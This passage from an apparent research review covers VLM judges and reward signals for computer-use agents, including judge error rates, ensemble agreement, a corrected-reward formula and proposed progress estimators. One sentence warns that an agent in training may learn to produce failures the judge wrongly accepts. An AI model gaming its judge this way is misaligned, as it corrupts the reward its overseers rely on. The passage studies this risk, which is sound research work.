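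Accepting every action would be correct 52.6% of the time. GLM-4.5V does clearly better, but it approves more than half of the bad actions. Even the best method approves about a quarter of them. The best method did worse on another benchmark, which labels every step instead of selected ones. It found 57% of the errors, and only 31% of the steps it flagged were actually errors.

Changing the prompt made GPT-5 much stricter without making it more accurate overall. Strictness may matter little for training if it affects all actions equally. In the PRO-CUA tests, one judge approved about half of the proposed actions and the other more than 70%, yet the agents trained with them succeeded almost equally often. The training rule compares actions proposed for the same page, so a uniform bias cancels out, though a preference for a particular wrong button would not.

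Accepting verdicts only when several judges agree can make them more reliable. With three combinations of models and prompts, 82% of the accepted "good" verdicts in *CUARewardBench* were correct. But the judges agreed on only about 45% of the actions, so more than half would receive no score. *CUARewardBench* does not train an agent this way.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, show how far an agent can get without step scores. A VLM looks only at the last screenshot and decides whether the task succeeded. Training with these verdicts raised success on OSWorld from 28.3% to 41.8%. The researchers then corrected the reward for the judge's average error rates:

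corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m),

where the verdict is 1 or 0, f is the share of failures that the judge accepts and m is the share of successes that it misses. If f is 0.10 and m is 0.20, a positive verdict is worth 1.29 and a negative one −0.14. This raised success slightly further, to 43.2%. The correction assumes fixed error rates, but an agent in training may learn to produce the failures that the judge accepts. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest that progress estimators could help agents learn from fewer attempts, but warn that they would need additional calibration and could introduce new biases.

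### An untested transfer

In their overviews of step-by-step rewards for GUI agents, neither Shang and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues mention an estimator trained on the time between screenshots or on shuffled frames from screen recordings. These robot methods remain largely untested on computers.

Suitable recordings already exist, including the 22,625 human demonstrations that Song and colleagues used. Researchers could keep one screenshot per action, hide the clock and train a network to predict how many actions separate two screens for a given instruction. They could then compare agents trained with and without this prediction as a reward, using the same check for success. GVL would be easier to try, since it needs no training. Researchers could shuffle the screenshots from failed attempts and see whether a VLM's progress percentages fall when an agent makes a mistake, but not when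 it correctly goes back.
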